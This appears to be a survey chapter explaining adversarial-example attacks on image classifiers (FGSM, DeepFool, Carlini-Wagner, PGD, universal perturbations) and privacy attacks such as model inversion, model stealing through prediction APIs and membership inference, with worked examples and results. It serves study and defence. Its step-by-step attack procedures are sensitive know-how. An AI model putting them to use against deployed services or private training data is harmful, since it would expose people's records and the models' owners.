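"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports tests of the fast gradient sign method on several networks. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a softmax classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the altered test digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, mislabelled 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. With ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network mislabelled 87.15% of the altered images.

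None of these budgets is comparable with the current standard of 8/255. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the range from white to black, and the change is plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits. They rescaled the CIFAR-10 images to give pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5, and their ε of 0.1 applies on that scale. Their only demonstration of an invisible change was on an ImageNet photograph, where ε was 0.007.

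### Many small steps

The linear approximation gets worse as the picture moves away from its starting point. A made-up loss with two pixel values shows what can go wrong. Let the rise in the loss be

r₁ + 0.1r₂ − r₁r₂,

with r₁ and r₂ both limited to between −1 and 1. At the start the gradient is (1, 0.1), so the fast method jumps to (1, 1). The loss rises by only 0.1, because the last term cancels most of the gain. Now suppose the attacker takes steps of 0.25 and computes a new gradient after each. After the first step, at (0.25, 0.25), the second entry of the gradient is −0.15, so the attacker reverses direction on the second pixel. Five more steps lead to (1, −1), where the loss has risen by 1.9, the most that the budget allows.

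Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this as the basic iterative method. Its update is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Clip( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∂J/∂x at x⁽ᵗ⁾) ).

Clip moves any pixel value that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 255, back to the nearest permitted value. The step size α was 1 on this scale, and the attack ran for enough iterations to let a pixel change by the full ε, with 10 iterations for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16.

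ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds, so an attack that only raises the loss may just change the predicted label from one breed of sled dog to another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore added a targeted version. It picks the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the original picture, then moves the picture against the gradient of that class's loss, which makes the class more probable.

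They compared the methods on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, using all 50,000 validation images. The fast method halved the accuracy even at ε = 2, but raising ε as far as 32 reduced it little further. The basic iterative method was more effective for every ε below 48. The least-likely-class method made the network misclassify most of the images it had classified correctly, even at fairly small ε.

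They also tested whether the perturbations would still work on printed pictures. They printed clean and altered pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in ordinary indoor light, cropped the photographs automatically and gave them to the same network. They did not adapt the perturbations to the camera. The table gives the share of pictures that Inception v3 labelled correctly when ε was 8.

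| Attack | Clean file | Altered file | Clean photo | Altered photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 77.5% | 30.4% | 70.6% | 49.0% |
| Basic iterative | 73.5% | 26.5% | 72.5% | 51.0% |
| Least likely class | 78.4% | 0.0% | 76.5% | 69.6% |

Each row comes from 102 randomly chosen pictures, so a difference of a few percentage points means little. The difference for the least-likely-class method is too large to be chance. That method fooled the network on every file, but printing and photographing the pictures removed most of the effect. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods find finer patterns that depend on exact pixel values, which a camera easily disturbs. The cruder fast method survived best. With ε = 16, the network correctly labelled only about 36% of the fast method's pictures, both as files and as photographs.

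### Stepping to a flattened boundary

The fast method does not give a good estimate of how close an image is to the decision boundary. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) returned to searching for the smallest perturbation, with a much faster method than L-BFGS.

With two classes and a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, the boundary is a flat surface, and the shortest way to it is straight along w. The smallest perturbation is

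r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂².

A deep network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool approaches it in steps. Each step replaces w with the gradient of f at the current point and moves the image to where the boundary would be if f were linear. DeepFool repeats this until the label changes, then multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02, because the steps can end exactly on the boundary instead of beyond it.

With more than two classes, the attacker aims for the boundary with the smallest estimated distance. To estimate the distance to the boundary with a wrong class k, the attacker divides the gap between the raw scores of the current class and k by the length of the difference between the gradients of those scores. Suppose the raw scores are 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "truck", and the gradient differences have length 4 for "dog" and 10 for "truck". The estimated distances are 2/4 = 0.5 and 4/10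 = 0.4, so the attacker aims for "truck", even though "dog" has a higher score. The method also works for other norms. For L∞, the attacker divides by the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient difference and moves every pixel value by the same amount.

DeepFool usually changed the label in fewer than three steps. The table gives the average ratio of the perturbation's L2 length to the picture's, with the time per picture in brackets. The two CIFAR-10 networks ran on a laptop and GoogLeNet on a graphics card.

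| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.030 (0.22 s) | 0.13 (0.05 s) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019 (0.8 s) | 0.047 (0.08 s) | not tested |

The comparison between DeepFool and the fast method is somewhat unfair to the fast method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave the fast method a single ε for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the pictures, so most pictures were changed more than they needed to be. They also measured the changes in L2, although the fast method is designed for L∞. When they measured in L∞, DeepFool's advantage on Network in Network fell from about five times to three.

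Like every gradient method, DeepFool can go wrong where the slope is misleading. In the earlier example of an SVM with two support vectors, it overshoots the boundary when starting from (0.5, 0) and never reaches it from (2, 0). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

### One perturbation for most pictures

All these attacks need new gradients for each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation v that would change the labels of most pictures. It has to satisfy two conditions:

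- ‖v‖ ≤ ξ, where ξ is the budget
- for a picture x drawn at random, x + v gets a different label from x with probability at least 1 − δ.

The attacker collects a set of pictures and starts with v = 0. For each picture x whose label does not yet change when v is added, the attacker uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra perturbation that moves x + v across the boundary. The attacker adds this perturbation to v. If v now exceeds the budget, the attacker replaces it with the nearest vector inside the budget. For L∞, this means clipping every entry to between −ξ and ξ. The attacker goes through the set repeatedly until v changes enough labels.

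In the main experiment, the set contained 10,000 ImageNet training pictures. The budget was 10 out of 255 in L∞, or 2,000 in L2 on the same scale, which is about 4% of the L2 norm of an average picture. The researchers then added v to the 50,000 validation pictures, which they had not used to compute it.

| Network | Labels changed, L∞ budget | Labels changed, L2 budget |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
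| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |

These figures are not error rates. They count every picture whose label changed, including pictures that the network had mislabelled to begin with.

A perturbation computed from only 500 pictures, fewer than one per class, changed GoogLeNet's labels for more than 30% of the validation pictures. Going through the pictures in a different order produced a quite different perturbation that worked about as well. The classifier tended to assign the altered pictures to a few dominant classes, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that those classes occupy large regions of the input space.

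The attacker needs gradients and a sample from the data distribution to compute the perturbation v. After that, anyone who has v can add it to a new picture without computing anything else or querying the model.

### Carlini and Wagner's objective

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner took up the original problem of the smallest perturbation for a chosen label in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They kept the trade-off between size and success but replaced the loss. With t for the chosen label and δ for the perturbation, the attacker solves

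minimise ‖δ‖ + c · h(x + δ), where h(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ).

Z(x′)ᵢ is the raw score of class i. When κ = 0, h is the amount by which the best other class leads the target. If "cat" has a raw score of 5 and the target "dog" has 3, then h = 2. Once the "dog" score reaches the "cat" score, h is zero, and the optimiser can improve the objective only by shortening δ. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target leads by κ, so the classifier makes the mistake with more confidence.

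Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of h on MNIST digits. With randomly chosen targets, one version that used the raw scores always succeeded, while an otherwise identical version that used the softmax probabilities succeeded in only 44% of cases. Cross-entropy, which most earlier researchers had used, also always succeeded, but its perturbations were about a quarter longer. In their measurements, the gradient of the cross-entropy objective averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original picture and 2⁻¹ near the closest adversarial one. This difference is so large that no single value of c can balance the two terms throughout the search.

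The pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. If an optimiser cuts them back after each step, it can interfere with methods that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem with a change of variables,

δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1) − xᵢ.

Since tanh is always between −1 and 1, xᵢ + δᵢ is always between 0 and 1. The attacker can therefore optimise over w without any constraint. (The w here is a set of search variables and has nothing to do with the network's weights.) For the L2 attack, the full problem is

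minimise over w: ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · h(½(tanh(w) + 1)).

They minimised this with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes, and used a modified binary search to find a small c that worked. To avoid poor local minima, the attacker can also start from several random points near the picture. Finally, the attacker rounds each pixel value to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store. Rounding hardly matters when ε is 0.1, but it can undo perturbations as small as these, so the attacker then searches over single pixel values to restore the attack.

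The other two norms, L0 and L∞, needed different procedures. L0 only counts changed pixels, so it has no useful gradient. The attacker instead runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributed least, and fixes it at its original value. The attacker then repeats this with the remaining pixels until the L2 attack fails. The gradient of the L∞ norm affects only the largest change, so the optimiser reduces one pixel's change while another grows. Carlini and Wagner replaced this norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ, and lowered τ by 10% each time all the changes fell below it.

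On CIFAR-10 with random targets, Carlini and Wagner's L2 and L∞ attacks always succeeded. The average perturbation size was 0.33 for the L2 attack and 0.013, or about 3.3/255, for the L∞ attack. The fast gradient sign method reached the target only 51% of the time, even with the best ε for each image, and needed an average L∞ size of 0.029. The basic iterative method did nearly as well as the new L∞ attack, with an average of 0.014 and no failures. On ImageNet, when any wrong label would do, the average L2 size was 0.32 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.91 for DeepFool, so the distances measured with DeepFool were far from minimal.

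Carlini and Wagner wrote that on ImageNet they could obtain any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, but their averages suggest that this isn't typical. In their untargeted L∞ attack, the largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.004, or about one step on a 255-step scale. The average was 0.006 when the target label was random and 0.01, or about 2.6 steps, when it was the least likely label.

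The attack was usually 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L∞ attacks, but never took more than a few minutes per picture. They built it partly to break defensive distillation, a training method that had stopped earlier attacks by making the gradients after the softmax vanish. The figures above are from undefended networks that are now obsolete. Their CIFAR-10 network classified only 80% of ordinary test pictures correctly, while the best networks at the time reached 95%.

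### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, returned to the fixed budget. The attacker's problem is

maximise J(x + δ, y) over all δ in S,

where S is the set of permitted perturbations, in their experiments an L∞ budget. They needed a reliable solution because they wanted to use the worst perturbation for each picture in adversarial training.

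Their attack, projected gradient descent or PGD, has almost the same update as the basic iterative method:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∂J/∂x at x⁽ᵗ⁾) ).

The projection Π replaces a point outside the budget with the nearest point inside it. For L∞, this is the same as clipping. The attack is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. The main addition is the random start. In the version described in *Torchattacks* (2020), a paper on a software library for attacks, the attacker adds a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value before following the gradient.

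A random start matters because a run can get stuck. With the two-pixel loss above, a run that starts at (−0.9, 0.9) soon reaches the edge r₂ = 1. The loss is 0.1 everywhere along that edge, so the run stops there. A run from the centre reaches a loss of 1.9. An attacker who restarts from several random points keeps the result with the highest loss.

To study how much the starting point matters in real networks, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five pictures from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. The runs ended at different places, about as far apart as random points in the budget would be, but their final losses were very similar, with no outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

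From this they conjectured that no attack that relies only on input gradients will find much higher losses than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD withstands every attack of this type, which they call a first-order adversary. The evidence is suggestive but limited, because repeating one method shows that its results are consistent, and a different method could still do better. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that rare points with a much higher loss may exist, and argue only that they are hard to find with gradients. Carlini and Wagner's experiments also show that success can depend on which function's gradient the attacker follows.

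Their best adversarially trained networks kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. Later researchers tested whether longer runs and more restarts lower such figures. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that, for one defended classifier, increasing the attack from 100 to 1,000 steps lowered robust accuracy only marginally, and extra restarts changed little. Restarts can help more with other attacks. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which extends DeepFool's approach, adds restarts at half the distance of the best adversarial example found so far. It cites earlier work in which restarts helped especially against networks trained for robustness.

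### What each attack optimises and needs

| Attack | What the attacker optimises | Norm | Information used for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | Smallest perturbation for a chosen label | L2 | Loss and its input gradient at many points |
| Fast gradient sign | Largest loss within a budget | L∞ | Sign of one input gradient |
| Basic iterative | Largest loss within a budget | L∞ | Sign of the input gradient at each step |
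| DeepFool | Smallest perturbation for any wrong label | L2, adaptable to others | Raw scores of all classes and their input gradients at each step |
| Universal | One perturbation within a budget that changes most labels | L2 or L∞ | None, once the attacker has computed it from other pictures |
| Carlini and Wagner | Smallest perturbation for a chosen label | L0, L2 or L∞ | Raw scores and their input gradients at many points |
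| PGD | Largest loss within a budget | L∞ or L2 | Sign of the input gradient at each step for L∞, the gradient itself for L2 |

If an attacker finds the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake on each picture, the share of pictures that need a perturbation larger than ε is the robust accuracy at budget ε. One set of attacks therefore covers every budget. An attacker who maximises the loss has to start again for each budget, but each attack is usually quicker, which matters to anyone who repeats it throughout training. The highest loss within a budget does not always cause a mistake, because every perturbation within the budget may leave the picture on the correct side of the decision boundary.

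Researchers usually describe all these attacks as white-box, and Carlini and Wagner assume complete access to the architecture and parameters. That is more access than the attacks need, because they use the weights only to compute scores and input gradients. Kurakin and colleagues omit the weights from their notation because the weights stay fixed. If a service returned the raw scores and their input gradients for any submitted picture, an attacker could carry out every attack in the table without seeing the weights.

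The attacks differ widely in how many gradients they compute. The fast method computes one. DeepFool computes one per class at each step, or about 10 per step for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. When Carlini and Wagner compared objectives, they ran 10,000 steps for each of 20 values of c, which took 200,000 gradients for one picture and one target. Most of those steps were a precaution, since Adam usually came within 5% of its best result in the first 1,000 steps.

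L∞ attacks that follow the sign of the gradient do not even require the sizes of its entries. For example, a linear classifier with weights 0.01 and −0.01 is a very different function from one with weights 5 and −0.002, but the most damaging L∞ perturbation is the same for both. An attacker who knows only the signs of the weights can therefore find the best perturbation without having anything close to a copy of the model.

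None of the attacks requires knowing which pictures were in the training set. The universal attack needs a sample of pictures from the same distribution as the training data. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used pictures from the training set itself, but the method doesn't require this.

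## 2014 to 2017: the first attacks that extract private information, and how they are measured now

Between 2014 and 2017, while some researchers were changing images to fool classifiers, others worked out how to extract private information from trained models. They found ways to infer a patient's genes, reconstruct a face from a name, copy a model's weights, and tell whether a record had been in the training set. Of these attacks, only face reconstruction follows an input gradient, as attacks on deep image classifiers do.

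### A patient's genes from a drug dose

The right dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of variants in two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Medical researchers had published linear models that predict the dose from a patient's genes, age, weight and other facts, but often kept the patient records private. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, asked whether somebody who knew a patient's dose could use such a model to work out the patient's genes, an attack they called model inversion.

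Their attacker can query the model but doesn't need its weights. The attacker also knows the patient's stable dose, some background such as age and race, how common each attribute value is, and how large the model's errors tend to be. VKORC1 has three possible variants. The attacker fills in each one, gets the model's predicted dose, and computes

weight of a variant = (how common it is) × (how likely the model's error would be if the variant were correct).

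If other attributes are unknown too, the attacker adds up the weights over their possible values. The attacker then guesses the variant with the largest total.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that the variants G/G, A/G and A/A occur in 40%, 40% and 20% of patients, and that the model predicts doses of 40, 30 and 20 milligrams a week for them. The model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the patient takes 22 milligrams a week. The relative likelihoods of the errors are 0.20, 0.73 and 0.98. Multiplying each by the variant's frequency gives weights of 0.08, 0.29 and 0.20. The attacker guesses A/G because it has the largest weight, even though A/A, which is half as common, fits the dose better.

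On real data, guessing from the variants' frequencies was right 36% of the time, and the attack was up to 22 percentage points more accurate. But it was only about 4 points more accurate for the 2,644 patients in the training data than for other patients. The attacker mostly learned how genes relate to dose, which applies equally to people whose records the researchers never had.

This makes the attack hard to prevent without making the model less useful. Fredrikson and colleagues found that differential privacy with a budget ε of 1 or less stopped the attacker from predicting the genes accurately. In simulated clinical trials, though, models with ε up to 5 raised the risk of death and other harm to as much as 1.26 times that of ordinary fixed dosing. Differential privacy limits the influence of one record, so to hide a relation that holds across thousands of records, it has to add so much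 noise that doctors can't use the relation either.

### Survey answers from a decision tree

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, tried the same method on decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of questions about a record. Customers of BigML, an online machine learning service, had published such trees. One was trained on a survey of how Americans like their steak, which also asked whether they had ever cheated on a partner. The researchers tried to infer the answers of 332 respondents.

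Some trees could only be queried, while others could be downloaded. A downloaded tree also contained the number of training records that had followed each path through it. With these counts, the attacker identified 21.1% of the people who had admitted to cheating, or about 12 out of 57, without wrongly accusing anybody. Overall accuracy does not reflect this well, because it was 86.4%, only slightly better than the 82.9% from guessing "no" for everybody.

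In a second survey, 16,127 people had said whether they had watched a pornographic film in the past year. The counts, which a user does not need in order to get a label, raised the share of the attacker's "yes" guesses that were correct from 38.8% to 100%, although the attacker found fewer than 1% of the people who had said yes. On both surveys, the attacks worked much better against people in a tree's training data than against others.

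### A face from a name

Trying every possible value is hopeless for a photograph with 10,304 pixels. For faces, Fredrikson and colleagues used gradient descent on the input instead. They trained three classifiers to name the person in a black-and-white photograph. The data covered 40 people, with seven training photographs of each. The attacker knows a person's name and can use the classifier, but has no photographs of that person. Writing pₜ(x) for the confidence that image x shows person t, the attacker minimises

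c(x) = 1 − pₜ(x) + a(x).

The term a(x) holds anything else the attacker knows, such as a blurred photograph of the victim, and is otherwise zero. The attacker starts with an all-black image and repeats

x⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = Process( x⁽ⁱ⁾ − λ · ∂c/∂x at x⁽ⁱ⁾ ),

where λ is the step size and Process can remove noise or sharpen the image. The attacker stops when the cost is low enough, when it has stopped improving, or after a fixed number of steps, and keeps the image with the lowest cost.

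An attacker who sees only confidence scores can still estimate the gradient by slightly changing one pixel at a time, which takes 10,305 queries per step for a photograph of this size. Rounding the reported scores made the inversion attacks much less effective, probably because it hides how such small changes affect the scores. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the rounding.

To measure success, they asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to pick the victim out of a line-up using the reconstructed face. For a softmax classifier with no hidden layers, workers were right more than 80% of the time on average, and the most skilled nearly 95% of the time. Results were worse for networks with one and two hidden layers, but still far better than chance. The softmax classifier also had the highest error rate on ordinary photographs, 7.5%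 against 4.2% and 3.3% for the other two, so in this small test the reconstructions were most recognizable for the least accurate model.

### Inversion beside a targeted perturbation

Apart from the processing step and any extra term, this update is the same as the one used to make a targeted perturbation. An attacker who wants the classifier to output label t can lower the cross-entropy −ln pₜ, while one who wants to reconstruct person t's face lowers 1 − pₜ. The gradient of −ln pₜ is 1/pₜ times the gradient of 1 − pₜ, so the two gradients point in the same direction at every image.

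| | Targeted perturbation | Face inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting image | A real picture | An all-black or random image |
| Direction | Higher confidence in the chosen class | Higher confidence in the chosen class |
| Limit on the change | A budget or a penalty on size | None, apart from the range of pixel values |
| Success | The classifier gives the chosen label | A person recognises the face |

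A classifier that takes two pixel values as input illustrates how far the results of the two attacks can differ. Its confidence in class t is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = 4x₁ − 4x₂. For a picture of another class, at (0.2, 0.6), its confidence in t is 0.17. Within an L∞ budget of 0.25, the manipulation attacker moves the picture to (0.45, 0.35), which raises the confidence to 0.60 and changes the label. The inversion attacker starts at (0, 0) and ends at (1, 0), where the confidence is 0.98.

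The inversion attacker can't tell from the scores whether the attack has worked, because high confidence doesn't show that the image resembles the training pictures. If the training pictures of class t were (0.8, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.1), then (1, 0) matches neither of them and exaggerates what separates class t from the other class.

Adversarial perturbations make this problem worse. If a barely visible change can make a deep network confident in the wrong class, an image can score highly for a person without looking like a face. The inversion attacker therefore needs some knowledge of what faces look like, and the denoising and sharpening steps supply a little of it. In evasion attacks, Biggio and colleagues' density term similarly pulled the search towards plausible inputs.

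A more basic objection is that inversion recovers a class average and not a training record. The softmax classifier shows why. Each training step changes the weights wₜ of class t by a multiple of the current picture, adding it if it shows person t and subtracting it if it doesn't. If the weights start at zero, wₜ ends up as a blend of training pictures. The input gradient of pₜ is

pₜ (wₜ − Σₖ pₖwₖ),

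so the attacker builds the face from these blends. The result is recognisable because all the pictures added for class t show the same person. For a class such as "truck", the same procedure would blend thousands of different trucks and reveal no particular photograph. Linking a face to a name is still a breach of privacy, but it doesn't establish which photographs were in the training set.

### Solving for a model's weights

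Confidence scores can also give away the model itself. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues treated each score as an equation with the weights as unknowns. For a two-class logistic regression, the confidence is p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b))), and rearranging gives

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = w·x + b.

The attacker chose x and can read p, so this is a linear equation in w and b. With n features there are n + 1 unknowns, so n + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for them.

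Suppose the hidden weights are 2 and −1, and b is 0.5. The input (0, 0) gets a confidence of 0.622, which transforms to 0.5, so b is 0.5. The input (1, 0) gets 0.924, which transforms to 2.5, so the first weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. The input (0, 1) gets 0.378, which transforms to −0.5, so the second weight is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. Rounding the scores to two decimal places barely helps the owner here, since the attacker would still get 1.95 and −0.98 for the weights and 0.49 for b. This attacker can change the inputs by large amounts, unlike one who estimates a gradient.

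The attack takes 3,073 queries for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image. After that, the attacker can compute the most damaging perturbation for any image without querying the service again. For this kind of model, access to the scores is therefore as useful as access to the weights for any purpose.

Neural networks and classifiers with more than two classes give nonlinear equations, and the attacker may recover only a good approximation. The method doesn't work on decision trees, but there the confidence value roughly identifies the path an input took, which helps the attacker map the tree. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated their attacks on BigML and Amazon Machine Learning and built copies that behaved very much like the originals. Without confidence scores, they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

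### Shadow models

Having a copy of a logistic regression doesn't directly show who was in its training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri and colleagues looked for membership in the model's behaviour. Their attacker learns from shadow models how the target is likely to treat members and non-members:

1. Collect records similar to the target's training data and train several shadow models on them, using the same online service if the target came from one.
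2. Give each shadow model its own training records and some records that it has never seen, and label the resulting confidence scores "in" or "out".
3. For each class, train an attack model to tell "in" scores from "out" scores.
4. Query the target with the record in question and give the scores to the attack model.

The method works if models trained on similar data in a similar way behave alike. The attacker needs the model's scores, a source of similar data and a way to imitate the training, but doesn't need weights or gradients. The experiments used 10 to 100 shadow models.

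The results varied widely. When half the candidates were members, 71% of the attack's "member" predictions on CIFAR-10 were correct, according to Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figure was 97%, but the target model classified only 20% of its test pictures correctly. Against a model of census records that was almost equally accurate on training and test data, the figure was 50.3%, about the same as random guessing.

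### Overfitting and the loss threshold

Those results suggest that the signal comes from overfitting, where a model does better on its training records than on new ones. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), Yeom and colleagues concluded that overfitting is enough to make a model vulnerable to membership inference. For example, an attacker can guess that every record the model labels correctly is a member of the training set. The true-positive rate, the share of members flagged, is then the model's training accuracy, and the false-positive rate, the share of non-members flagged, is its test accuracy. Any gap between the two accuracies gives the attacker an advantage.

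The loss reveals more about membership than the predicted label does, because training keeps lowering the loss on members after their labels are correct. One CIFAR-10 network is only modestly more accurate on its training pictures (99.9%) than on test pictures (93.6%), but its average loss is 0.0032 on the training pictures and 0.2272 on the test pictures, 71 times as much. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 99.7% and 80% for the correct class.

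Yeom and colleagues' attack classifies a record as a member of the training set if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. This takes one query and no shadow models, though the attacker must know the record's correct label. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that such a threshold was nearly as accurate as a neural network trained on shadow models.

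The rule makes mistakes because some pictures are easier to classify than others. A clear photograph of a truck can have a very low loss even if the model has never seen it, while an odd photograph may keep a fairly high loss after the model has trained on it. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer calculated that on CIFAR-10 the threshold caught 99% of members but also flagged about 44% of non-members.

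### The likelihood-ratio attack

One remedy is to replace the single global threshold with a threshold for each record, calibrated to that record's difficulty. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes this change as a great improvement. The standard attack of this type is LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*.

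The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record in question in the training set and half without it. For each one, the attacker takes the confidence p in the correct class and computes ln(p/(1 − p)), the same transformation that turned scores into linear equations. The results roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the models that had the record and another to those that didn't, then computes

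Λ = (height of the "in" curve at the target's value) / (height of the "out" curve at the target's value).

If Λ exceeds a threshold, the verdict is "member".

In an example with two pictures, all the curves have a standard deviation of 1. For the easy picture, the "in" curve is centred on 6 and the "out" curve on 5.5. The target's value is 6, which is a confidence of 99.8%, and Λ is only 1.13. For the hard picture, the curves are centred on 4 and 0. The target's value is 3, which is a confidence of 95.3%, and Λ is about 55. A loss threshold would rank the easy picture as the more likely member, but LiRA ranks the hard one far higher, because a model that hadn't trained on it would rarely be so confident.

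An offline version that needs less computation uses only models trained without the record, so the attacker can train them before choosing whom to investigate. The attacker then checks whether the target model's confidence on the record is unusually high for a model trained without it.

Carlini and colleagues also changed how researchers measure these attacks. Average accuracy doesn't show whether an attacker can identify anybody with confidence, so they proposed reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or less. By this measure, most earlier attacks did poorly, and LiRA was ten times as powerful.

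*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) shows that an average can mislead. It compares a global threshold with offline LiRA on CIFAR-10. The AUC, a common average, is the chance that an attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member. The global threshold had an AUC of 60.0%, and offline LiRA had 55.6%. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the global threshold found 0.097% of members, no better than chance, while offline LiRA found 3.26%.

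### What a positive verdict is worth

Even a low false-positive rate doesn't make a verdict reliable if few candidates are members. If π is the share of members among the candidates, the share of positive verdicts that are correct, called the precision, is

π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. Suppose an attack has a true-positive rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the attacker tests 100,000 people.

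- If 50,000 are members, the attack flags 500 of them and 50 non-members. A positive verdict is correct about 91% of the time.
- If 1,000 are members, it flags 10 of them and 99 non-members. A positive verdict is correct about 9% of the time.

Researchers usually test attacks with equal numbers of members and non-members, but somebody who wants to know which residents of a city took part in a medical study faces far more non-members than members.

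Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues argue that earlier tests also favoured LiRA in other ways. The target models were overconfident on their training data, and researchers had set the decision threshold using the target's own members and non-members, which an outsider can't do. In the re-evaluation, the attacker still has 256 shadow models and data from the same distribution as the target's training data, but must set the threshold using the shadow models. The target's owner uses standard measures against overfitting, such as varying the training pictures more. In some tests, the owner also uses transfer learning, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet.

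The table shows the results for CIFAR-10. The loss ratio is the average test loss divided by the average training loss. The true-positive rates come from thresholds set on the target, and the precisions come from thresholds set on shadow models. Both use a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Training | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | True-positive rate | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
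|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in earlier tests | 93.6% | 71 | 10.27% | 91.9% | 51.2% |
| Less overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.72% | 72.8% | 21.6% |
| Less overfitting and transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.52% | 37.3% | 5.2% |

On this dataset, the more accurate models leaked less. The last row also uses a different network architecture, so transfer learning may not account for all of the improvement. On CIFAR-100 and a dataset of shopping records, the measures against overfitting lowered accuracy by one to two percentage points when the researchers used them alone.

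A stricter false-positive rate gives better precision but is hard to measure. At a rate of 0.001%, the model in the middle row had a precision of 66.5% when 1% of candidates were members, but the figure varied greatly between targets. Each target had about 25,000 non-members, and 0.001% of that is 0.25 images. A threshold set on the target itself therefore allowed no false positives, so the precision was automatically 100%.

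Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues then repeated the experiment 12 times, changing only the random seeds. At the 0.001% rate, LiRA flagged 4,833 pictures in at least one run but only 367 in all 12, so an auditor who wants to protect the most vulnerable records can't rely on the pictures flagged in one run. The ranking of pictures from most to least exposed was more stable. The variation between runs doesn't make a released model safe, because an attacker targets only that model, not the others that retraining could have produced.

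Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer go further in their critical review, calling membership inference a weak threat under realistic conditions. They examined 13 attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset, using four criteria: the target model was not heavily overfitted; its accuracy was close to the best available; the attack was reliable, meaning that at least 95% of its positive verdicts would be correct if 10% of candidates were members; and the attack required a reasonable amount of computation. Only 16 combinations met the reliability criterion, and none met all four.

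Some of these conditions are debatable. The review treats any attack that needs two or more extra models as requiring too much computation, which rules out LiRA however well it works. Yet Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 in about 29 hours, which a determined attacker could manage. The two papers share authors, so they aren't independent confirmations of each other.

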